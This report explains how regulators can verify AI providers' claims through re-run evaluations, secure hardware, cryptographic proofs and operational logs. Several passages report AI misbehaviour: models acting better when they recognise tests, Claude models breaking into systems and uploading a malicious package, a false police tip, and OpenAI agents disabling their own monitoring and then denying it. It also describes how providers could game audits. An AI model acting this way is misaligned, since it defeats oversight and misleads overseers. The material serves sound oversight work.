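*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the expense by proving the model's test score instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well those weights score on them. This is useful for checking a claimed result, but it does not reveal which data the developer trained on.

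A valid proof of training would also not show that the manifest is accurate. It would show that the developer used the files hashed into the root, but the file labelled "licensed news articles" might contain something else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes such proofs for fine-tuning, calls verification "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". Someone would still have to open a sample of the files to check that they match their labels.

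Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs could become affordable for frontier models. In their design, the developer commits to its data, initial weights and model structure before training, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run. Network recorders provide independent evidence of the run, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The developer then has to prove only the steps that the auditor picks. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, plus the cost of the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system, and the design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both of which leading developers now rely on heavily.

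No one has publicly demonstrated a proof of training data for a complete frontier run. The 2-billion-parameter model in Liu and Sharma's tests is about 1/200 the size of Llama 3.1. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that regulators still depended on developers' reports about training and had no technical means of checking them.

For now, an authority has to combine a random sample of files with computing records, and replay a segment of training under supervision where the suspicion justifies the cost. Replay is possible only if the provider kept its checkpoints, random seeds and data order. Storing these is cheap compared with training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of Llama 3.1's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, and that a hundred copies would fit easily in the storage of a large computing cluster. Regulators could require providers of new models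 to keep these records long before anyone perfects the cryptography.

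## Checking evaluations by running them again

An authority can check a provider's safety test results by running the tests itself. Repeating a test often takes only a few hours, whereas replaying even one segment of a large training run can take hundreds of thousands of chip-hours. The hard part is making sure that the authority's test measures the same thing as the provider's.

### How the harness affects the score

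A test score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the small language model Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A compressed version of the model scored 51.4%, or 57.4% when they left out replies that the scoring software could not read. The uncompressed model, with room for longer texts, scored 58.9%. The developer had reported 66.7% after showing the model five solved examples before each question. Chance also affected the scores. The compressed version scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% in three set-ups that differed in the machine or the number of processor cores.

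Similar choices affect safety tests. The table shows how each part of a harness could make a chatbot look less willing to comply with harmful requests.

| Part of the harness | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Add 500 requests that any model refuses to 500 difficult ones | 20 failures in 500 (4%) become 20 in 1,000 (2%) |
| Prompts | Include a warning about misuse that the product's own instructions lack | The model refuses more often in the test than in use |
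| Tools | Test without web search or the ability to run code | The model fails at harmful tasks that it could complete in the product |
| Number of tries | Ask once, although a determined user might ask ten times | A failure rate of 2% per try hides one of about 18% over ten independent tries |
| Scorer | Use software that misses half of the harmful replies | A true rate of 4% appears as 2% |

A provider can have good reasons for such choices. For instance, if it sells a model without web search, it should test it without web search. The inspector has to find out whether the test harness matches the product.

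### Changing one thing at a time

The authority first obtains the test harness, the settings, the exact version of the model, and every prompt, reply and score. It should also ask for records of repeated and abandoned runs, because a provider may have run a test five times and reported only the best result.

Inspectors then re-score a sample of the replies, which requires no access to the model. Suppose the provider's scorer found 20 harmful replies in 1,000. The inspectors read those 20 and a random selection of the other 980. If the scorer missed another 20 harmful replies, a selection of 150 has more than a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Two people should score each reply separately, since people also disagree about what is harmful.

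Re-scoring is expensive when an expert must judge every reply. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the model's owner does most of the evaluations and the auditor repeats only a few. The number of repeats grows with 1/g, where g is the size of the error the auditor wants to catch. If the auditor estimated the rate without the owner's help, the number of evaluations would grow with 1/g². To catch an error of one percentage point, the auditor would need roughly hundreds of checks with the protocol and tens of thousands without it.

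Inspectors should next run the provider's harness, unchanged, on the deployed version of the system, so that only the model and its surroundings can differ from the original test. They should compare the two runs prompt by prompt, because the prompts with different results may have something in common, such as a language or a subject.

Finally, the authority runs tests that it has written and the provider has never seen. In the benefits case, these would include many applications from seasonal workers, whom the software firm's test almost entirely left out. If a model does much worse on the new tests than on the old ones, it may have learned the old ones in training, or the new ones may be harder. To find out which, the authority can give both sets to several other models. If those models score equally well on both, the first explanation is more likely.

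### Two per cent or four?

Suppose a provider reports that its chatbot complied with 2% of harmful requests. The authority sends 1,000 requests of its own to the deployed version and finds 40 cases of compliance, or 4%. For a rate p measured on n requests, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.04 and n = 1,000, this gives 4% plus or minus 1.2 points, or about 2.8% to 5.2%. The provider's figure is well outside that range. If the true rate were 2%, the authority would find 40 or more cases less than once in 10,000 attempts, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference.

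This calculation treats the provider's 2% as exact, but the provider also measured it on a sample. If the provider found 20 cases in 1,000 requests, the 95% interval for the gap between the two rates is about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which still excludes zero. If the provider found four cases in 200, the interval runs from slightly below zero to 4.3 points, so the two results could be compatible.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If the authority's 1,000 requests consist of 100 requests, each worded ten ways, the model may respond the same way to all ten wordings. In the worst case, the authority's interval widens to 0.2% to 7.8%, which includes the provider's figure.

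Even a real difference can have an innocent cause. Before accusing the provider of misreporting, the authority should rule out these explanations:

- The two sides define compliance differently. Applying both scorers to both sets of replies would reveal this.
- The authority's requests are harder. Running the provider's own requests again would help to show whether they are.
- The provider changed the model, its instructions or its filters after the test. Deployment records should give the date.
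- One side tested the whole product and the other reached the model without the product's filters.
- The settings differ, such as numerical precision or the maximum length of a reply.
- One side left out unreadable replies and the other counted them.

A provider may also point out that its model gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this happens even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove the randomness. But such variation normally turns some passes into failures and some failures into passes. It can explain why a particular request failed in only one of two runs, but not why the overall failure rate doubled.

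If none of these explanations holds, the provider's figure was wrong from the start, but if the system has changed since the test, the figure may have been right at the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. The authority should attach such conditions to its 4% figure.

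### Whether the public gets the tested model

Re-running a test reveals little about a deployed system if the provider directs inspectors to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists substitutes a provider could use: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. The fine-tuned variant is probably the most troublesome for a safety test, because a provider could train a copy of its model to refuse more often and have inspectors test that copy.

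Inspectors would struggle to detect such a copy from its answers. Fingerprinting tests compare a service's replies with those of known models. According to *CertClaim*, a model derived from the advertised one tends to resemble it more than any other known model, so it passes. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also describes checks based only on behaviour or style as often weak against realistic substitution.

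Comparing hashes of the weights provides stronger evidence, but each comparison covers one machine at one moment. A large provider may serve a model from thousands of machines and route some customers to another model. Inspectors should therefore choose production machines at random, return without notice, and check the routing rules and system prompt as well as the weights. They can also take real requests from the provider's logs, run them on the tested model, and compare the replies with those users received.

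The hash comparison still relies on software that, on an ordinary server, the provider controls.

### When the company or the model recognises a test

A provider that knows which queries come from inspectors can answer them differently without changing models. In the example above, altering just 20 of 1,000 replies would turn 4% into 2%. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) argues mathematically that a few altered answers can dramatically change an audit's conclusion. It proposes a protocol that a regulator would impose on the provider to make such changes more likely to be noticed. Without such a safeguard, careful cheating is hard to catch. In the substituted-answer experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a probe given only the predictions did no better than guessing.

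Even if the company is honest, the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some leading models could often tell the two apart. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test, and some behaved better in those cases. A larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

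The most practical remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. The authority can build them from real requests, with the personal details changed, and send them through ordinary customer accounts. EU product inspectors may already use a cover identity for this. The authority can also compare its test results with the logs. If a model complied with 1% of harmful requests in tests but 4% of similar requests from users, one possible reason is that it recognized the tests. Another is that users were more persistent than inspectors.

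### Switching off the provider's logging

Article 2(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the European Commission to make the provider of a general-purpose model disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Without this power, a provider could save the test prompts, train its next model on them, and pass the next evaluation without making the model any safer. The provider could also work out from the prompts what the Commission suspected.

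The rule keeps the tests secret, but the provider can still tell which server the inspectors are using, because it has to set up their access and a server with its logging switched off is conspicuous. A dishonest provider would therefore know where to put a better-behaved model. Queries through ordinary accounts blend in with other traffic, but the tests stay in the provider's logs. The Commission could use both methods and compare the results.

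Companies have good reason to object on security grounds. The Commission can ask for access to weights, and security staff rely on logs to notice that someone is copying them. A spy who stole an evaluator's login could work on a server where nobody was keeping logs. If the weights later leaked, neither the company nor the Commission could easily tell whether the leak came from the evaluation.

A narrower order would meet most of this objection. The provider could stop recording prompts and replies but continue to record who connected, when, and how much data left the server. A thousand test replies take up a few megabytes and a large model's weights hundreds of gigabytes, so even a crude count of outgoing data would expose an attempt to copy the weights. The Commission could also keep a full log itself, although Article 2 does not require this. Article 3(2) requires the Commission to assess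 the security arrangements of any outside experts before it appoints them.

The final wording is slightly more favourable to companies than the draft. According to dig.watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would have let the Commission have logging measures disabled and removed. The final regulation mentions only disabling them, so a provider can reasonably expect to switch them back on afterwards.

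### Running the tests in secure hardware

Secure hardware could keep the tests secret without switching off the security logs. The usual kind is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a report containing a hash of the software when it starts inside the enclave, and anyone can check the signature against the chipmaker's key.

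Schnabl and colleagues designed an audit around it:

1. The enclave starts from a publicly available software image, and the chip signs a report confirming this.
2. The provider sends in its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in encrypted tests and scoring code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the tests and the scoring code, and the enclave publishes the statement.
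5. The provider also serves the public from enclaves, so users can check that the model answering them has the same hash as the tested one.

The weights stay hidden from the auditor and the tests from the provider. The last step also gives much better evidence than any comparison of writing style that the public gets the tested model. However, nobody can re-score an evaluation from its overall result alone, so an authority should also ask for the model's replies.

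The prototype was small and expensive to run. It ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors because the enclaves did not support GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU.

Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from running models in secure mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, although poorly configured software lost 30–40%. Their main results come from a model with 229 billion parameters, and they also ran one with 397 billion. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared secure and ordinary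 runs on the same machine. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, added signed evidence about particular operations, including model evaluation, with less than 11% overhead on common operations. Slowdown is therefore no longer a good reason to reject secure hardware, though most of these figures are for running a model securely rather than for a complete audit.

The authority has to trust the chipmaker's design, the chipmaker's protection of the signing keys, and whoever can physically reach the machines. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attacks. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that these systems are not inherently secure against a physical attacker, and that chipmakers have accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed. Chantasantitam and colleagues' security claims don't cover physical attacks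 or side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing.

This matters more in a state audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company under investigation may control the data centre. The authority should have the tests run in a building the company does not control, or inspect the machines itself. It could also repeat the tests on another manufacturer's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the results more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, since breaking one enclave is enough to leak them.

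Most large services are not ready for this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's and Amazon's main AI model services do not offer attested answers, although both companies sell secure computing. It estimates that companies could start offering them within two to three years if required to. An attestation would show only which model and tests ran, not whether the tests were good or whether the model recognised them as tests.

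### Proving the answers mathematically

With zero-knowledge proofs, the authority does not have to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each test reply, it then sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply, and the authority checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Until recently this was practical only for small models. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one answer from a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on a far larger model. The table compares it with Sable and FlashProve-Next, which other researchers published the same month.

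| System | Largest model | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of normal service | Covers at most 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens | Does not keep the weights secret |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters, or 4 billion in a development setting | 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on the smaller model | Allows a set share of errors |

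FlashProve is too slow to use on every reply a company sends, but it is fast enough for an audit. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it runs at about 110 tokens a second on one H100. At that rate, a thousand tests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours. Checking the proofs on 24 processor threads, at 17 seconds per proof, would take the authority just under five hours. Long agent tasks such as those in ExploitGym would not fit within 1,024 tokens.

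Each proof also covers less than an inspector might expect. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply by default. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choice of words. It also accepts a shortened reply as complete, so a provider could cut off a reply before the harmful part.

A more basic problem is that the proof applies to a converted model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that FlashProve and similar systems prove the computations of a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve models that use floating-point arithmetic and round differently. According to Solberg, FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. One different word early in a reply can turn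 a refusal into compliance, so the two versions may have different failure rates. The authority would have to test both, or the provider would have to serve the converted version.

The alternatives have other drawbacks. Sable covers whole replies, including the random choice of words, but closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the computation and works with the model as the company serves it, but at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This limit may be strict enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is too loose for a safety test, where changing a few words can hide a failure. Lowering the limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much work.

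Mathematical proof still requires the authority to trust standard cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them.

A valid proof also does not show that the public uses the committed model. To check that, the authority could collect replies through ordinary accounts and only afterwards demand proofs for a random selection of them. A provider that had used a different model could not supply the proofs. An honest provider could supply them only if it served the public a version of the model whose replies the system can prove.

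## Checking operational logs

An authority needs detailed operational logs to reconstruct how a system treated a particular person in the past, because tests show only how it responds to inspectors. Many systems don't produce such logs. Verma and colleagues list the lack of effective logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI, and report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

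### What the logs must contain

The table uses the benefits assistant to show which records an inspector needs and who would usually have them.

| Record | What the inspector learns from it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, case number and request identifier | Which entries in different organisations' logs belong to the same decision | All three, if they pass the identifier on |
| Model version | Which model to run again | AI company, and the software firm if it saves the version with each reply |
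| Prompt version and settings | The standing instructions the model was following | Software firm |
| Input | What the model actually received, after other software had shortened or reformatted it | Software firm; the agency has the original application |
| Output | The fraud score and summary, as well as the final flag | Software firm; the agency may have only the summary and flag |
| Tool calls and their results | What the assistant looked up or changed, and what came back | Software firm, and whoever runs the tool |
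| Permissions | Which data and actions were open to the assistant at that moment | Agency |
| Human overrides | Who accepted or rejected the flag, and when | Agency |
| Configuration changes | What changed, when, and on whose authority | Whoever made the change |

Engineers tend to neglect the last row, because a configuration change isn't part of any one decision. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's AI standard for its own agencies suggests recording who modified a system, under what authority and why. An auditor would judge a manager who lowered the threshold for a fraud flag to catch a known gang differently from one who did it to meet a savings target.

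### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists particular records only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

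Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so if the agency runs the assistant on its own servers, the software firm may have no logs to keep. The AI company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant, and these articles don't require it to record which version of its model answered a request. The software firm should therefore save that information itself.

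Six months is a short time to keep logs that an audit may need. In the benefits case, the charity noticed the delays after a year. If the AI company had changed its model in the fourth month, the agency could by then have lawfully deleted the logs from both before and after the change, and an order to preserve data could not have recovered them. A minimum of two or three years for decisions about benefits, jobs or credit would match how long people take to complain, although the agency would have to protect the personal data for longer.

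Technical standards should make Article 12 more concrete. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, groups the events to log under headings that closely follow the article. It also sets requirements for how a provider chooses the specific events and reassesses that choice. An authority should ask for the provider's reasoning, since a provider that never logged tool results may say it judged them irrelevant.

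Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the draft European standard builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and that a provider following the European standard would be presumed to comply with the Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is listed for publication on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply, so firms that wait for the final text will have little time to rebuild their logging.

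### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose the assistant flagged a hotel cleaner who works only in the tourist season, and her housing support arrived eleven weeks late. The inspector starts from her case number.

1. The agency's case record shows that the assistant flagged her application at 09:14 on 3 March and that a caseworker accepted the flag 40 seconds later. Without a record of the caseworker's action, nobody could tell whether the assistant or a person had sent her case for a fraud check.
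2. The case record includes a request identifier, which leads to the matching entry in the software firm's log. Without the identifier, the inspector would have to guess which of several hundred requests that morning was hers.
3. The entry contains the input and output. The cleaner had named her employer, but the assistant wrote that it could find no such employer and gave her a fraud score of 0.62. Without the input, the inspector could not rule out that she had left the name off.
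4. The assistant had looked up the hotel in a register of seasonal employers, and the register had returned "access denied". The assistant treated this as if the hotel were not listed. Without the result of the tool call, the inspector would probably conclude that the model had made up its finding.
5. The agency's permissions log shows that the assistant's account lost access to the register on 26 February, during a security review. Without this log, the inspector could not date the problem or identify the other applicants it affected.
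6. The configuration log shows that on 24 February the agency lowered the threshold for a flag from 0.70 to 0.60, and that it later raised it again. Without this history, the inspector would compare the score of 0.62 with today's threshold and be unable to explain the flag at all.
7. The software firm saved the model version with each reply, and the version changed on 1 March. The inspector runs the same input 20 times on each version. The average score is 0.57 on the old version and 0.62 on the new one. Without the version number, the inspector would not know which model to run.

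The inspector then repeats the test on the new version with access to the register restored, and the average score falls to 0.31. So the lost permission, the lower threshold and the new model were all necessary for her score to reach the threshold and trigger the flag. The AI company would have seen only a routine update in its own log.

### Running a logged session again

Anthropic used a similar technique to study the break-ins by its Claude models. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Researchers later restarted that model from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely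 to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

An inspector should treat a model's logged reasoning as a claim to test, as they would a caseworker's explanation. Testing it means rerunning the model from a chosen point in the session, which requires the full record up to that point, including tool results, and the model version and settings. A log of final answers alone is not enough. The rerun also depends on the provider keeping old versions of the model in working order, which the logging duties don't require.

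### Logs that nobody reads

Good logs are of little use if nobody looks at them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives.

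Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is Claude submitting sensitive forms it should not have, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The tip did little damage, but a complaint could hardly have exposed it, because the police had no reason to think an AI model had sent it. A daily search of the model's actions for forms submitted to outside websites might have found it within a day, provided the logs recorded these submissions in a searchable format.

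Other incidents went unnoticed for longer. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic that the earliest break-in it had told them about, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's later searches found a break-in from January that nobody noticed until August. Both happened in internal tests, to which the six-month minimum doesn't apply. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the transcript of the January break-in would have been gone by then.

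Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep audits alongside continuous automated monitoring of the parts of a system that change quickly, such as its configuration and its behaviour through the API. An authority could require the company to run this monitoring and report the results. The authority would still need to search the logs itself occasionally, because the monitoring covers only the problems the company thought to look for.

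### Random samples and targeted searches

Serious faults can be very rare. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one session out of 100,000, an inspector needs to read about 300,000 randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This estimate uses the same formula as sampling training files; as a rule of thumb, the number of sessions needed is three divided by the rate of the fault. At two minutes per session, the reading would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work.

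Software can do the first reading, but it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, 300,000 sessions produce about 3,000 false alarms and, on average, three real cases. A person can check 3,000 sessions in about 100 hours, so reviewing the flagged sessions by hand is feasible.

Random sampling is impractical for finding the rarest events. The four break-ins that Anthropic found involved seven test runs in a collection of roughly 481 million transcripts. A random sample would need about 170 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven. Anthropic instead searched the whole collection for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

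A targeted search is much more efficient, but it can miss what the searcher did not expect. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic found the set only while assembling transcripts for METR. OpenAI's first selection for METR's reviewers was also far from complete.

Software that reviews transcripts can also be misled by their contents. Anthropic tested new monitors that rely on the model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. An inspector could run a second search on the actions alone.

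Targeted searches also distort rates. Cases behind complaints will contain far more faults than ordinary cases, and will leave out people who never realised that something had gone wrong. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate but may contain nobody from a small group. The authority can correct for both problems by dividing the logs into parts, sampling each part at random and weighting the results:

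total faults ≈ (flagged sessions × fault rate among them) + (other sessions × fault rate among them)

Suppose a search flags 10,000 of a million sessions. Inspectors read 1,000 of the flagged sessions and find 50 faults, which suggests about 500 among all the flagged ones. They also read a random sample of 3,000 from the other 990,000 and find none. By the rule of three, the fault rate there is probably below 0.1%, so the authority can report about 500 faults in the flagged sessions and probably no more than 990 in the rest. Without the random sample, it might have reported 500 as the total.

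The authority should write its own search query and draw its own random sample from the complete log. If the company selects the sessions, it may leave out those that reflect badly on it or misunderstand what the authority wants.

### Showing that nobody has altered the log

A company under investigation may be tempted to delete entries. Chained hashes can hold it to its original record. Each log entry carries a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

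hₖ = H( entryₖ, hₖ₋₁ )

Here hₖ is the hash stored with entry k. If someone deletes entry 500, the hash of entry 501 no longer matches, because its calculation used the hash of entry 500. Editing an entry also causes a mismatch.

But a company that controls the whole log can delete entry 500 and quickly recalculate every later hash. To make such changes detectable, the company has to deposit the latest hash outside its control, for instance with the authority every hour. If it then rewrites the chain, the new version will not match the deposited hashes. The company could still alter entries made since the last deposit without being caught, so frequent deposits are better.

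Chained hashes cannot reveal an event that the system never logged, but two simple measures can help. The logging software can write an entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, so that switching it off leaves a gap. Inspectors can also compare the records of different organisations. If the agency's system sent 41,200 requests in March and the software firm's log contains 41,150, the firm has to explain the other 50. Inspectors can check both counts against a third in the AI company's bills.

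A hash also can't restore a deleted entry, so someone outside the software firm needs a copy of the log. The agency could require the firm to send it the full log every night, or the firm could deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian. A second custodian should then hold the key, because otherwise the firm could claim to have lost it when the agency asks for the log.

The AI system itself may also compromise the logs. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Logging software should therefore run under a separate account that the AI system cannot change, and inspectors should never accept an agent's own report that logging was on.

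### Protecting the people in the logs

An application for housing support may mention debts, illness or a violent partner. Conversations with a general chatbot can be even more intimate, and the users didn't expect an official to read them. The EU's data protection law requires organisations, including public authorities, to process no more personal data than they need for their purpose.

Inspectors can keep to this by starting with totals and asking for more detail only when something in the totals needs explaining. To find out whether the assistant flags seasonal workers more often, they need the flag, the date and the type of employment for each application, but not names, addresses or the applicants' letters. If it does, they may then need the full text of a few dozen cases to find out why.

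The agency can replace names with codes in the records it gives inspectors. Each person should keep the same code throughout, so that inspectors can see whether the assistant flagged the same applicant three times. The codes should be random, because if the agency hashed national identity numbers instead, anyone could identify applicants by hashing every possible number and looking for matches. Hashes of log entries have the same weakness when an entry is short and easy to guess. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it solves this. If the agency later deletes the entry and its random number, the remaining hash reveals nothing about the person.

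Replacing names with codes protects people only partly, because free text often identifies its author. An applicant who writes that she cleans the only hotel on a small island is easy to find. Software can remove some of these details, but it will miss others and may remove facts that explain the decision.

Remote queries let auditors analyse logs without receiving the text. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes such a system for user logs, built with the organisation's PySyft software. The auditor writes code on mock data and submits it, as in the workaround that Casper and colleagues describe for models. If the company approves the code, a server loaded with the real log runs it and returns only the answer.

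OpenMined designed this for voluntary cooperation, so the company can refuse any question. In a state audit, the company should instead have a short period to object on stated grounds, such as privacy, and an independent official should rule on any objection. The company could also load a doctored log. To detect this, the inspector's code can first recalculate the chain of hashes and compare it with the hashes the authority holds.

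Answers can still reveal information about individuals. If one query counts all flagged applicants in a village and another counts all except hotel workers, the difference may be a single person. The server can refuse to report on very small groups or add a little random error to each count, but it also has to keep track of earlier queries, because queries that look harmless alone may identify someone when combined.

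OpenMined also points out that the company behind an AI system often doesn't know what happened to people afterwards. In the benefits case, the software firm has the fraud scores, the agency knows when each applicant got paid, and the tax office may be the only body that knows who works seasonally. OpenMined proposes combining such records inside a secure enclave, where each organisation can veto any use of its data. The authority would learn how much longer seasonal workers waited without any of the three organisations having to show its records to the others.

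This would not have been enough to explain the hotel cleaner's case, which depended on her own application and one failed lookup. To investigate an individual complaint, inspectors need the raw record. They can usually ask the person concerned for permission, and read only that case and the few others they need for comparison.

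## Who carries out the inspection: staff, skills, cost and independence

Reconstructing the hotel cleaner's case took seven steps, and few people could have done all of them alone. An inspection team needs roughly six kinds of specialist.

A machine-learning engineer repeats the provider's tests, compares versions of the model and checks that the copy under test is the one in production. A data engineer extracts the logs from each organisation and matches the entries that belong to the same decision. This is probably the slowest task, because every organisation stores its records differently. A statistician decides how many files or sessions to sample, and whether a difference between two failure rates could be due to chance. A security specialist looks for deleted or altered log entries and makes sure that no inspector takes away material they were only allowed to view.

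The subject expert and the lawyer don't need to program. In the benefits case, the subject expert would be someone who has decided housing claims and knows whether a caseworker can properly review a flag in 40 seconds. The lawyer writes the reasoned requests for source code, answers the company's objections and keeps the evidence in a form a court will accept.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant law. It does not set a minimum number of staff.

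### How many inspectors an authority needs

Suppose an authority audits 30 systems a year and puts six people on each for 12 weeks:

30 × 6 × 12 = 2,160 person-weeks

If each inspector works 44 weeks a year, the authority needs about 49 of them. Assuming each one costs €120,000 a year in salary, pension and office space, they cost about €5.9 million a year, or just under €200,000 per audit. Computing, travel and managers are extra.

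Forty-nine inspectors would be enough only if they spent every working week on audits. If training, appeals and false starts take up a quarter of their time, the authority needs about 65.

Few authorities have that many people to spare. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but these included economists, policy specialists and administrators, and the Office also promotes AI research and adoption. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff that year and a budget of about £66 million, but it has no legal power of inspection and tests models by agreement with the companies. The Dutch data protection authority began coordinating the oversight of algorithms in 2023 with an extra €1 million a year, due to rise by 2026 to €3.6 million, which would pay for 30 people at €120,000 each.

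Public bodies find it harder to hire inspectors because AI developers pay more. The AI Security Institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance added to the civil service salary. The AI Office hires many of its technical staff as contract agents, whose basic pay starts at roughly €4,500 a month before allowances. Leading developers have advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares.

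An authority would not have to match those salaries for everyone. If eight of the 49 inspectors are machine-learning engineers, raising the cost of each from €120,000 to €300,000 adds €1.4 million to the staff bill, an increase of about a quarter. A government would probably find it easier to fund that than to change its civil service pay scales.

### What national audit offices have found

National audit offices already employ inspectors with a legal right to see public bodies' records, and some have used it to examine AI. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed the governance, data and model quality, privacy, IT controls and ethics of nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. Only three met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. Two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing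 with the supplier on each side's responsibilities. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not verify for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

None of these findings depended on a model's weights. The outsourcing problem would also arise in the benefits case, where the agency uses the assistant but the software firm has the tests.

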